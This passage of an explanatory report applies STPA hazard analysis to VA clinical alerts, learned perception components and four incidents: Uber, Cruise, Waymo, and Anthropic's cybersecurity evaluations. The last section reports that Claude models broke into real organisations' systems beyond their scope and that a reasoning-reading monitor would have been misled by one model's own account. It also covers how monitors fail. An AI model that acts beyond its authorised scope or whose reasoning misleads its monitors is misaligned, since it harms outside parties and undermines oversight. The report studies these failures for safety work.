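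The analysis can also miss a hazard if the diagram has too little detail. For example, "eight nurse-hours a day" does not specify when those hours fall. If one nurse works from nine to five, a flag that appears at 5:05 p.m. waits almost 16 hours, so some of the 5.6 patients whom the nurse reaches will get help too late. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with an abstract diagram and adding detail gradually. This keeps the work manageable, but the analyst still has to guess which parts of the diagram need more detail.

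The analyst must also decide when to stop tracing causes. Step 4 has no rule for this, although Thomas criticises fault trees for lacking one. An analyst who has traced the missed patient to a low threshold, and the threshold to a wish for high sensitivity, could go on to ask why the hospital wanted that. Hopkins's rule of keeping the causes that somebody can control works here too. The analyst can stop at a cause once they can write a requirement that someone is able to meet.

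### The Veterans Affairs analysis

In *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report* (2025), Thomas, Kim and colleagues, including Leveson, applied STPA to the alerts that clinicians see at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to military veterans. The alerts come from clinical decision support, software that checks a patient's record and warns of problems such as a dangerous combination of medicines. The VA's version runs on a commercial record system, Oracle Cerner Millennium, and has about 4,000 rules that produce alerts.

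The team limited the boundary to finish within the contract period. It listed unsafe control actions for clinicians, the alert software, the health IT team that maintains the rules, and the clinical councils (groups of specialists who request new rules). It described the vendor, hospital administrators and regulators but did not list unsafe control actions for them. The six losses included injury to patients, burnout among staff and unacceptable cost.

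Some of the dangers involve software that works as designed. In one scenario, a clinician places a single order for two medicines that should not be taken together. The software may compare each new medicine only with those already in the record, so it raises no alert. A pharmacist might notice the problem, unless the patient collects the medicines from different pharmacies.

Another example is a rule that updates the weight used to calculate doses whenever staff weigh the patient. Staff on hospital wards value this rule because doctors there often forget to enter the weight, but cancer specialists want the weight to stay fixed during a course of chemotherapy. When a patient's weight changes at a routine appointment, the rule makes the chemotherapy plan inaccurate, and the specialists have to review it again by hand.

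From its scenarios, the team drew seven "systemic factors", weaknesses that affect many parts of the system:

1. Nobody uses much of the feedback, and some of it is late or missing. No group monitors how often clinicians override each rule, and detailed logs disappear after 30 days. Some rules supplied by the vendor are several versions out of date.
2. The health IT team mostly reacts to problems. It usually learns that a rule is broken only if a clinician chooses to report it.
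3. Resources are short. Three or four people manage all 4,000 rules, and the computers are under strain as more hospitals join the system.
4. Oversight is inadequate. The team found no effective hazard analysis by the vendor or the VA, and apparently no government requirement for one.
5. Priorities compete, as with the rule about patients' weight.
6. The rules have no clinical owner who follows changes in medical guidelines and checks whether each rule still works.
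7. The health IT team does not hear the results of investigations into patient harm, even when a rule was directly responsible.

The five recommendations follow from this list. The VA should appoint a formal owner for the rules, in a role that survives staff turnover and reorganisations. It should look for problems in advance, including by requiring a hazard analysis of the software. It should set up a simple process for the vendor to announce changes, and employ enough people to both monitor and repair the rules. When a patient is harmed, investigators should check whether a rule contributed to the harm or could have prevented it.

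*The Deeper Causes Behind Alert Fatigue in Automated Systems* (Thomas, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software produced 10 million alerts in 30 days. Clinicians overrode 85.1% of alerts by one count and 92% by another. The slides treat these rates as the share of "nuisance alerts", meaning alerts that are false or need no action. This is doubtful, because the second count includes messages that only inform the clinician and have just an "OK" button. A handful of rules, several about business processes, account for most of the first count. A tired clinician may also override an alert that was right, which is the danger that worried the team.

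The slides also suggest that a nuisance rate above about 10% can make people perform measurably worse, and that above 10–30% the alerts are often worse than none. In the invented hospital, 49 of the 57 flags (86%) are false. But nurses who review 40 flagged patients a day reach 5.6 with sepsis, compared with 0.8 if they chose 40 at random from all 500. The flags are therefore useful there as long as the nurses keep taking them seriously. The slides say the acceptable rate depends on context, and the thresholds make more sense as a reason to watch for fatigue than as a reason to switch off a system.

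The analysis describes the VA's organisation better than it describes the size of the danger. The 2018 handbook recommends linking unsafe control actions to particular hazards, but the analysis does not do this, which makes some of the actions hard to assess. For example, one listed action is that the health IT team "does not accept a rule request when it is actually technically feasible". But a feasible rule may be useless, and accepting every feasible rule would add to the flood of alerts that the same team describes. Linking this action to a hazard would have required a narrower context, such as when the rule would prevent serious harm.

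Many of the scenarios also came from interviews with the VA's experts, so it is hard to tell how much STPA added. An experienced auditor who asked the same people what worried them would probably have heard about the 4,000 rules and the three or four staff. The pair of medicines in a single order is better evidence for the method, because an analyst can find it by asking when the software should raise an alert but does not.

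## What changes when a component is learned from data?

The invented hospital could specify its sepsis model only by two averages, sensitivity and specificity. Nobody wrote rules for which patients the model should flag. If the physicians had been able to write them, a programmer could have turned them into ordinary software, and the hospital might not have needed a learned model.

### A score instead of a specification

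To build a learned component, engineers start with a data set that pairs inputs with the right answers, such as photographs with boxes drawn around the pedestrians. They choose a training objective, a formula for how far the component's answers are from the right ones, and a training program adjusts the component's internal numbers to reduce that distance. Then they score the component, for example by the share of pedestrians it finds in photographs kept out of training.

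According to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, a learned component's specification is its set of training examples. This specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Even a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, has about 10³⁰¹⁰ possible versions. Engineers have to assume that the component will treat a new picture much like similar ones in the data. The committee doubts that anyone could write a formal definition of "there is a car in this image" to replace the examples.

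The examples can also contain patterns that nobody meant to teach. The National Academies describe a program for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Such a program can get an excellent score if the test photographs also show bears in snow.

This makes it much harder to say whether a component is working as designed. At the batch reactor, anyone could read the instruction to hold the settings and confirm the computer had followed it. The designers of the bear program wanted it to recognise bears, and it gave the right answers on their photographs, but they never designed the rule it used. Its score was the only written requirement they could check.

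### Five missed frames

A component can reach its target score and still act unsafely. Suppose a car is travelling at 14 metres per second, about 50 km/h, when a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. The car can brake at 7 m/s², so it can stop in 14 metres, with 6 metres to spare. Its camera takes ten frames a second, and a learned detector checks each frame for pedestrians. The car brakes as soon as the detector detects one.

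The car moves 1.4 metres between frames. If the detector misses the pedestrian in four frames and succeeds on the fifth, the car has travelled 5.6 metres and can still stop in time. After five misses it has travelled 7 metres and can no longer stop in time.

The specification allows the detector to miss a pedestrian in 1% of frames, and the detector misses exactly 1%. Frames taken a tenth of a second apart look almost the same, so a detector that misses someone in a dark coat against a dark wall will probably miss them in the next frame too. If misses were independent, the chance of missing a pedestrian in five consecutive frames would be 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. If every miss persists for as long as the pedestrian is in view, the chance is 1 in 100.

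Real detectors presumably lie somewhere in between. If *m* is the share of frames with a miss, and *r* is the chance that one miss follows another, the chance of five misses in a row is

*m* × *r*⁴

The table uses *m* = 1% throughout, for a fleet whose cars meet 1,000 such pedestrians a day.

| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Chance of five misses in a row | How often the fleet brakes too late |
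|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1 in 10 billion | Once in 27,000 years |
| 10% | 1 in 1 million | Once in about 3 years |
| 50% | 1 in 1,600 | About 4 times a week |
| 90% | 1 in 152 | 6 or 7 times a day |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 10 times a day |

The detector's score is the same in every row, so engineers who tested it on separate photographs rather than video could not tell which row applied.

The choice of remedy also depends on whether the detector's misses are independent or persistent. A camera with twice the frame rate would give the detector nine chances to see a pedestrian instead of five. This would cut the risk to 1 in a billion billion if the misses were independent, but would not help if they were persistent. A radar would help with persistent misses, as long as it did not miss the same pedestrians as the camera.

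### Is this a failure, an interaction or neither?

Nothing failed by Leveson's narrow definition, because the detector missed no more frames than its specification allowed and the brakes worked. The collision is therefore a component interaction accident. Counting every miss as a failure, on the grounds that the detector's job is to find pedestrians, would mean that any real detector fails routinely. It would also give the same failure rate, 1%, for the safest and the most dangerous row of the table.

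The car industry has a separate term for this. An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems and assumes that the car would be safe if they did what their designers intended. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), better known as ISO 21448, deals with hazards that remain when there are no such faults. The cause of such a hazard is a functional insufficiency, which ISO (2022) divides into two kinds:

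- **An insufficiency of specification.** For example, an incomplete rule about following distance lets a car with adaptive cruise control get too close to the car in front.
- **A performance insufficiency.** This is a technical limit, such as the short range of a sensor.

An insufficiency causes harm only when a triggering condition exposes it. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a car and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a car. For the missed pedestrian, the triggering condition would be the dark coat against the dark wall.

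ISO also describes insufficiencies that are dangerous only when combined with insufficiencies in other elements, an idea close to Leveson's interaction accident. The standard's bibliography includes her 2011 book and the STPA handbook.

ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, so the argument about the word "failure" is still open. It treats the two separately because they need different measures, which is a better reason than a difference in definition. For insufficiencies, engineers can change or restrict the function, test it in known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and monitor the cars after sale.

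The two kinds of insufficiency are hard to tell apart in a learned component. The data are the specification, so if the detector misses people in dark coats because the data set had too few of them, the specification was insufficient. If the data set had plenty of examples and the detector still could not learn to recognise them, the detector's performance was insufficient. Engineers may not know which is true until they have collected more data and retrained the detector.

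### Four places in a control loop

*STPA* analysts need to know what a learned component does in the control structure, because its role determines which questions they can still answer. The pedestrian detector is a sensor. An ordinary temperature sensor can stick, drift or stop sending readings, and an analyst can list these failures in a few minutes. A learned sensor's errors depend on what is in the picture, so instead of trying to list them all, the analyst can ask how long an error might last and what the car will do in the meantime. The National Academies recommend designing the car to drive cautiously when its sensor readings are uncertain. If it cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, it should slow down as it approaches, or turn up its headlights at night.

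A learned component can also form part of a controller's process model, for example by predicting where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. On Mars Polar Lander, the probable error was a single stored value, and engineers could find where the program should have cleared it. A neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may have no single value that means "pedestrian ahead". The analyst can still ask what happens if the process model is wrong, but cannot inspect the network to see whether it is. Separate modules for perception, prediction and planning leave more of these values open to inspection.

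When the learned component is the control algorithm, it chooses the commands. Engineers often train such a controller by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives points for good results. Suppose they award one point for every minute saved and deduct 1,000 for every collision. The controller with the best score will then make any manoeuvre that saves a minute if the chance of a collision is below 1 in 1,000. The points therefore set an acceptable level of risk that no engineer would write into a safety requirement. The analyst can still list this controller's unsafe commands in the usual way, because "does not brake when a pedestrian is ahead" is dangerous however the controller makes its choice, but no written rule would explain why it might not brake.

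Finally, the component can advise a person, as the sepsis model does. The analyst then has to consider how the advice changes that person's behaviour. Suppose a program for reading X-rays is wrong in 5% of cases and the doctor catches 80% of its mistakes, so 1% of patients get a wrong diagnosis. A new version is wrong in only 2% of cases. If doctors come to trust it and catch only 40% of its mistakes, 1.2% of patients get a wrong diagnosis, which is more than before even though the program is more accurate. ISO lists overconfidence in a system as one cause of misuse.

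Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) note in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that an AI system can be both a controller and a controlled process, and that it may lead to a hazard even when it operates exactly as its developers trained it. The control structure for the car therefore needs a second loop, in which the developers train and release the detector and receive reports of how it performs on the road.

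### When the conditions change

A score describes how a component performed on one set of inputs. Distribution shift occurs when the inputs in use differ from those in the training data. The National Academies give three causes. The training data may not cover all the conditions in which the system will operate. Engineers may have trained the component in a simulator that differs from the real world. Or cases that were rare in training may become common, as when a hospital for military veterans buys a medical imaging system trained on data from a university hospital's patients.

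The last of these can happen without any new kind of input. Suppose the pedestrian detector misses 0.5% of frames by day and 3% at night. If 80% of the test frames come from daytime, its score is

0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 3% = 1%

A delivery company that drives mostly at night reverses the proportions and gets a miss rate of 2.5% from the same detector.

Engineers try to prevent this by defining an operational domain, the set of conditions in which the system may run. They might allow a car to drive itself only in daylight and clear weather. But the car then has to recognise fog, and if it uses a learned component to do so, that component will also make mistakes.

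New kinds of object appear even inside the domain. A novelty detector is supposed to raise an alarm when an input is unlike anything in the training data. It can do this only if the component represents the new object differently from familiar ones, and networks tend to learn only the features they need for their task. A network that can tell cars from lorries by size alone may treat any car-sized object as a car. Novelty detectors are also awkward to test, because once engineers have collected examples of a new vehicle, they will usually want to train on them, after which the vehicle is no longer new to the network.

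### Retraining changes the whole system

The National Academies conclude that developers of systems in such open surroundings need to keep finding new cases, collecting data and retraining. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) point out in *From Silos to Systems* that models that developers keep retraining on incoming data are harder to assess than a fixed physical product.

A new version of a detector can score better and still be more dangerous. Suppose the old version misses 1% of frames, and one miss in ten is followed by another in the next frame. By the formula above, the chance of five misses in a row is 1 in 1 million. The new version misses 0.5% of frames, but half its misses are followed by another. The chance is now 1 in 3,200, so the car brakes too late about 300 times as often.

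The braking software is the same in both cases, but its safety relied on an undocumented property of the old detector. The National Academies warn that small changes to the training data or the model's parameters can have very large effects on the system. After retraining, the analyst can usually keep the losses, the hazards and most of the unsafe control actions, but needs to re-examine the loss scenarios and every test result that depended on the old version.

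A component can also influence the data that its developers will use next. Suppose the fleet saves a recording only when the detector finds a pedestrian or the driver brakes. Out of 10,000 pedestrians, the detector misses 100. Drivers brake for 20 of these, and the other 80 get out of the way. The developers receive 9,920 recordings, including 20 misses, and calculate a miss rate of 0.2% when the true rate is 1%.

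If the developers retrain the detector on these recordings, they will also lack most of the examples it needs. In STAMP's terms, they are controllers with a wrong process model, and the detector they are supposed to correct is filtering their feedback. They can reduce the problem by saving some recordings at random and paying people to check them.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO 21448 applies to learned components but was not written mainly for them. Simkin (2023), in *AI and Functional Safety*, lists one section of an annex to the standard on the implications for machine learning. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, covers the subject in 172 pages. It deals with dangerous vehicle behaviour that results from an AI element's inadequate outputs, from systematic errors, or from random hardware errors.

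Its main additions concern the stages at which a learned component differs from ordinary software:

- Engineers derive safety requirements for the AI system, including limits on how often its inadequate outputs may occur.
- They treat the data set as a product with its own life cycle. It has requirements, a design, a safety analysis, verification, validation and maintenance.
- They collect data from vehicles on the road and keep re-evaluating the argument that the system is safe.
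- When they retrain the AI system, they also validate and approve it again before they redeploy it.

This would catch some of the problems in the pedestrian example. A safety analysis of the data set might reveal the shortage of people in dark coats, and renewed validation might reveal that the new version's misses last longer, but only if engineers choose to measure runs of misses and not just the average. The document covers machine learning in general, without details of particular methods such as deep neural networks.

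Both documents are still in their first editions, and ISO has marked both for revision, ISO 21448 in October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which has a lower status than a full International Standard. ISO plans a series of full standards under the number 8800, but in March 2026 the part on vocabulary was only at the preliminary stage.

### The gap between two professions

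The best image classifier cited by the National Academies, from a 2019 paper, correctly classified 97.0% of the pictures in a standard test. The National Academies contrast this with safety-critical systems, which commonly must have an error rate of no more than one in a billion. Their committee says that existing machine learning methods cannot close this gap on their own.

The comparison is of little use for judging any particular system. The pedestrian detector is right 99% of the time, but the chance that it makes the car brake too late can be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10 billion, depending on how its errors group together and how the rest of the car responds to them.

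According to the committee, machine learning researchers have mostly evaluated components on their own, usually by accuracy. Safety engineers want components whose behaviour they can explain and trace to a requirement, and researchers are still working on how to provide this. When the committee surveyed the field at the end of 2024, there were hardly any methods for evaluating a whole system with a learned component in the place where people will use it.

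The committee gives two answers that are in tension. It says learned components will never be perfect, so engineers must design systems that tolerate their errors, for example by adding radar. It also says researchers must redesign the components to keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their operational domain. Both would help, but an engineer releasing a car next year can rely only on the first.

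One of its proposals restores part of the missing specification. Engineers divide the operational domain into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing in the rain, and set an accuracy target for each according to how much harm an error could do. Teams then work out independently what data is needed. Agreement between the teams suggests that they have identified the right data, although people with the same training can overlook the same thing.

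Another proposal is for components to report how uncertain they are. When a detector reports 99% confidence, it should be right 99% of the time. This requirement has the same weakness as the score, because it is also an average. A detector could meet it and still make all its confident mistakes about people in wheelchairs.

### Can anyone analyse behaviour that nobody specified?

A hazard analyst normally asks how a system might depart from its intended behaviour, or how that behaviour might itself be dangerous. If nobody has specified what the detector should do with each picture, the analyst seems to have no intended behaviour to analyse.

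The reply is that STPA starts with the whole system. "The car must not hit a pedestrian" is a clear constraint, and people can tell when the car has broken it without defining a pedestrian in pixels. The unsafe control action, not braking when a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead, is just as clear. Given the car's speed and brakes, the detector must find the pedestrian by the fifth frame. This requirement was in neither the training objective nor the score, and it is more relevant to safety than either.

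Engineers can also test it. If they will accept one late braking in a million encounters, they need about 3 million encounters without any late braking to be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher. This is because, at a true rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no late braking in *n* encounters is about e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. A fleet that meets 1,000 such pedestrians a day would need about eight years, and strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever the developers retrain the detector. Simulation is faster, but its results depend on how accurate the simulator is.

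So the objection does not apply to the first three steps of STPA, because an analyst can identify the hazards, draw the control structure and list the unsafe commands without a complete specification of the detector.

It is much stronger against the fourth step, in which the analyst explains why an unsafe command might occur. The analyst could think of a handful of reasons why the nurse did not review a patient and check each one, and could read the program that ran on the reactor's computer. The reasons why a neural network misses a pedestrian lie in millions of internal numbers that have no individual meaning. An analyst can list outside conditions such as rain, darkness and a low sun, but there are soon too many combinations to check. The list may also omit the condition that matters, as with the snow behind the bears.

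Mathematical proof does not yet fill this gap. The National Academies committee reports that methods for proving properties of neural networks work only on small images and on networks orders of magnitude smaller than those used for vision. The proofs also mostly concern tiny changes to individual pixels, while a change in the weather alters the whole image. Testing has limits too, however much is done, because the test cases have to resemble what the system will meet later, and the committee says that nobody can check this for new kinds of object before the system goes into use.

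The analyst can still write one general scenario, "the detector misses the pedestrian for an unknown reason", and ask the designers to make the car safe when it happens. They might lower its speed near parked cars or add the radar. This is sensible and does not require anyone to understand the network. But the analyst does not know how often the detector will miss someone, or whether the radar will miss the same person.

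## Have accidents involving machine learning followed this pattern?

The detector in the pedestrian example missed exactly as many frames as its specification allowed, so only the design around it could explain a collision. In real accidents, investigators often find both a component that performed badly and a design that let its error lead to a loss. Four events have public accounts detailed enough to try to separate the two. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, a driverless taxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a street in 2023, and Waymo's driverless taxis blocked traffic during a power cut in 2025. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the computer systems of real organisations during tests.

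### Uber in Tempe

Uber had fitted a Volvo SUV with an automated driving system it was still developing. One employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, the car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. It first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away, and it tracked her until the impact. But its classification of her and its prediction of her path kept changing.

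| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
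| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path by combining its past positions with a typical goal for that kind of object. For a bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was normally to continue along the lane. By design, the software discarded the past positions whenever the classification changed. It had no goals for unknown objects, so it treated them as stationary. The woman was walking towards the car's lane, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the positions that showed this.

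The software might not have predicted her path correctly even if its classification had been steady. Whenever it briefly kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle", it predicted that she would travel along the next lane. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not account for jaywalking. Uber knew that jaywalkers were common, because it had used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to look out for them. The operators told investigators that they routinely encountered real jaywalkers.

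The software detected that a collision was coming 1.2 seconds before impact. To prevent violent braking after false alarms, Uber had programmed the car not to brake for one second while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. The operator got no warning when this delay began. After the delay, the car was to brake hard only if this would avoid the collision completely. If hard braking could only soften the impact, the car was to sound an alert and slow down gently. It sounded the alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

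Removing the delay before braking would have done little by itself. When the delay began, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the woman. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and allowed it to build up by only 5 m/s² each second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. If it had started braking at once within those limits, it would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. Uber later removed the delay and let the braking build up four times as fast. Together, these changes would have cut the impact speed to about 23 mph. The faster build-up alone would have made almost no difference, because only 0.2 seconds remained after the delay.

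The late prediction mattered more. By the same rough calculation, which ignores any lag in the brakes, the car could have stopped within Uber's original limits if the software had predicted the collision about 2.2 seconds before impact. By then, it had been tracking the woman for more than three seconds.

The Volvo also had a factory-installed emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, but Uber's set-up switched it off whenever the automated driving was on. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. Leveson warns about this kind of conflict between two controllers, and Uber avoided it by switching one of them off. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect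 sensors, so these results are probably optimistic. After the crash, Uber resolved the conflict by changing its radar frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system would have priority.

That left the operator as the only protection. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before. The NTSB concludes that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact. It names the operator's inattention as the probable cause and lists Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among contributing factors.

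People tend to stop paying attention when they monitor a machine that rarely needs help. Uber had put two people in each car, but it cut this to one in autumn 2017, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed the operator, so the company could have checked whether the operator was paying attention. In less than a year Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, but managers usually looked at the videos only after someone reported a problem. The NTSB found no evidence that anybody had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

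Much of the car therefore worked as designed, including the delay, the gentle slowdown, the discarded positions and the disabled Volvo brakes, although the classifier and the operator performed badly. The system lacked a constraint that the car must brake for anything moving into its path, however the software classified it. It also lacked an early warning to the operator and regular checks by her managers, which would have provided feedback.

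Better perception could well have prevented the death. Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and braked in time. But the new software also predicted that she would cross the road, so the simulation doesn't show that better classification alone would have been enough.

### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi ran over her and stopped, then started moving again to pull over while she was trapped underneath. Fortune (2024) reports that it dragged her 20 feet (about 6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

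Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the taxi correctly classified and tracked both the woman and the other car before their collision. It hit her because the other car launched her into its path. The taxi then classified its own collision with her as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* attributes this to mistakes about the woman's location, the part of the taxi that had hit her, and the taxi's own position on the road.

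Pulling over is a reasonable response to a side impact, because a car stopped in a traffic lane endangers other people. Given the collision that the taxi had registered, the part of the software that chose the manoeuvre apparently did what its designers wanted. In STAMP's terms, the controller had a wrong process model, as the Mars Polar Lander software probably did when it shut down the engines.

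This is the clearest of the four cases in which better perception alone would have prevented harm. If the taxi had detected a person in front of it, it would presumably have made the emergency stop and stayed where it was. A better classifier would not have helped with the first impact, since the taxi had already classified the woman correctly.

Still, the designers could have prevented the dragging without improving the taxi's perception. Suppose dragging somebody is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane until help arrives. The taxi should then pull over only if the chance that somebody is underneath is below 1 in 1,000. If 1 in 100 of the collisions it classified as side impacts left a person under the car, pulling over would on average do ten times as much harm as staying put, even though the classification would be right 99% of the time.

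The missing constraint was that the taxi must not move after a collision until a person or system has confirmed that nobody is underneath. The taxi had been tracking a pedestrian moments before it registered the impact, which was a strong reason to check. Exponent concluded that a human driver would have done better. A driver who had just seen a woman land in front of the car would probably have got out to look.

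Information also failed to reach the regulators above Cruise in the control structure. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise says one reason was that it had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. According to Fortune, Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. The omission did not cause her injuries, but a regulator that thinks the car simply stopped has no reason to ask what it does after stopping.

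Cruise paid for both of the main reports behind this account, which weakens the evidence. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the one on the company's dealings with regulators, and Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that the firm's clients include Cruise and General Motors. The report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors'. The other report, by Exponent, has parts blacked out in the published version. Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, analyzed the crash himself but also relied mainly on these two reports.

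### Waymo during the power cut

A power cut hit San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that it affected 130,000 customers at one point, and that videos showed several of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. The blocked traffic and stranded passengers were much less serious than the harm in the other road accidents, but they still count as a loss under Leveson and Thomas's definition.

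Waymo had designed its cars to treat a junction with unpowered traffic lights as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the power cut. In uncertain cases, a car could also request a confirmation check before crossing. So many cars requested checks during the power cut that a backlog built up. Some cars had to wait for an answer, which added to the congestion.

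The problem arises when many cars need help at the same time. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, and each needs a person's attention 1% of the time. If the cars need help independently, an average of 10 need it at any moment, and a team of 20 people is large enough more than 99.8% of the time. But if a power cut makes 200 cars request help at once, and each request takes a minute to handle, the last car waits about ten minutes, and many of the cars will soon reach another traffic light without power. An engineer who looked at one car at a time would see nothing wrong, because each car stops, requests help and follows the instructions it receives.

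Some of the waiting taxis were also blocking other taxis, according to a post by Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society. Staff might then have to move particular cars first to free the rest, which is difficult if the remote assistance system treats every car as independent.

On this account, the cars and the staff answering their requests did what Waymo had asked of them. The missing constraints included a time limit on waiting in a traffic lane and a cap on requests at the number the staff could answer. The invented hospital had the same problem when its model raised more flags than the nurses could review. The cars also lacked information about the power cut. If they had received data showing that the whole district had lost power, they would have had less need to send a request about each signal. Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2026 that Waymo was giving its whole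 fleet this kind of information.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it first put the cars into service, and that they worked well in smaller power cuts. It is now adapting them to its current scale. The checks became inadequate because the fleet had grown, not because they had become less reliable.

Requesting a check when confidence is low is a sensible way to cope with a learned component's mistakes, and the cars were supposed to do it. The backlog could still be blamed on poor component performance, because it would not have formed if the software had been confident about what to do at every dark signal. But if the checks prevented a mistake at one signal in 1,000, the cars would have made about seven more mistakes that Saturday without them. Waymo doesn't say how often the checks correct the cars. It also gives no figures for the number of requests,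 the size of the team or the waiting times, so outsiders cannot tell whether more staff would have been enough.

### Anthropic's evaluations

Anthropic tests how well its Claude models can break into computer systems so that it can decide which safeguards they need before release. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company disclosed that models had entered the real systems of three organisations during such tests. The set-up had three main parts:

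- **The evaluator.** Anthropic wanted to measure what the models could do, so it switched off the safeguards that block misuse in its public versions. Its instructions said that the environment was a simulation without internet access. They did not limit where the model could search.
- **The environment.** Another company, Irregular, had built a simulated network that contained the target. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environment was connected to the internet.
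- **The model.** Its task was to break into a machine in the simulation and retrieve a hidden piece of information.

In one scenario, the fictional target company had the same name as a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that its engineers normally check for such overlaps but missed this one. It also says that the model's instructions gave the target's addresses inside the simulated network. Anthropic says that no instructions stated which systems were in scope. Both statements can be true, because instructions can give a target's location without ruling out other systems.

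Up to this point, the case looks like a component interaction accident. Turning off the safeguards is reasonable in a sealed environment, and an internet connection can make a test more realistic if everyone knows about it. Combining the two was dangerous, and neither company knew they had been combined. In July, Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in how the models behaved.

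In September Anthropic changed its assessment. Its engineers had taken the recorded runs, altered the evidence the models saw at certain points, and restarted the models from there. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When the engineers made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If a wrong process model had been the whole problem, better evidence should have had more effect. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness.

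The other two models gave different results when the engineers reran their incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when the engineers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so a clear statement of scope might have prevented that incident. The third model, which Anthropic used for internal research, had originally stopped when it concluded that its target was real. It carried on in most of the reruns, which suggests that it stopped the first time partly by luck.

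The models therefore performed badly by their developer's own standard that they should behave properly even when other protections fail. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the copy really was a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also exceeded its scope in 9 of 43 runs of a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

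Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the original incidents. Nothing inside the tests should have been able to reach a system outside them, but nobody verified this before the tests began. Monitoring during the runs would also have helped, but reading a sample of the records afterwards would probably not have revealed the problem. Anthropic's first search of 141,006 runs found six in which a model had entered a real system, so someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of the six.

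Some monitors are also unreliable because they depend on the model's own account of what it is doing. A new monitor that Anthropic tried, which reads a model's written reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. The developers would then have been left with the same mistaken account that the model had written. Other monitors, which can block actions while a test is running, reliably caught the behaviour when Anthropic tested them.

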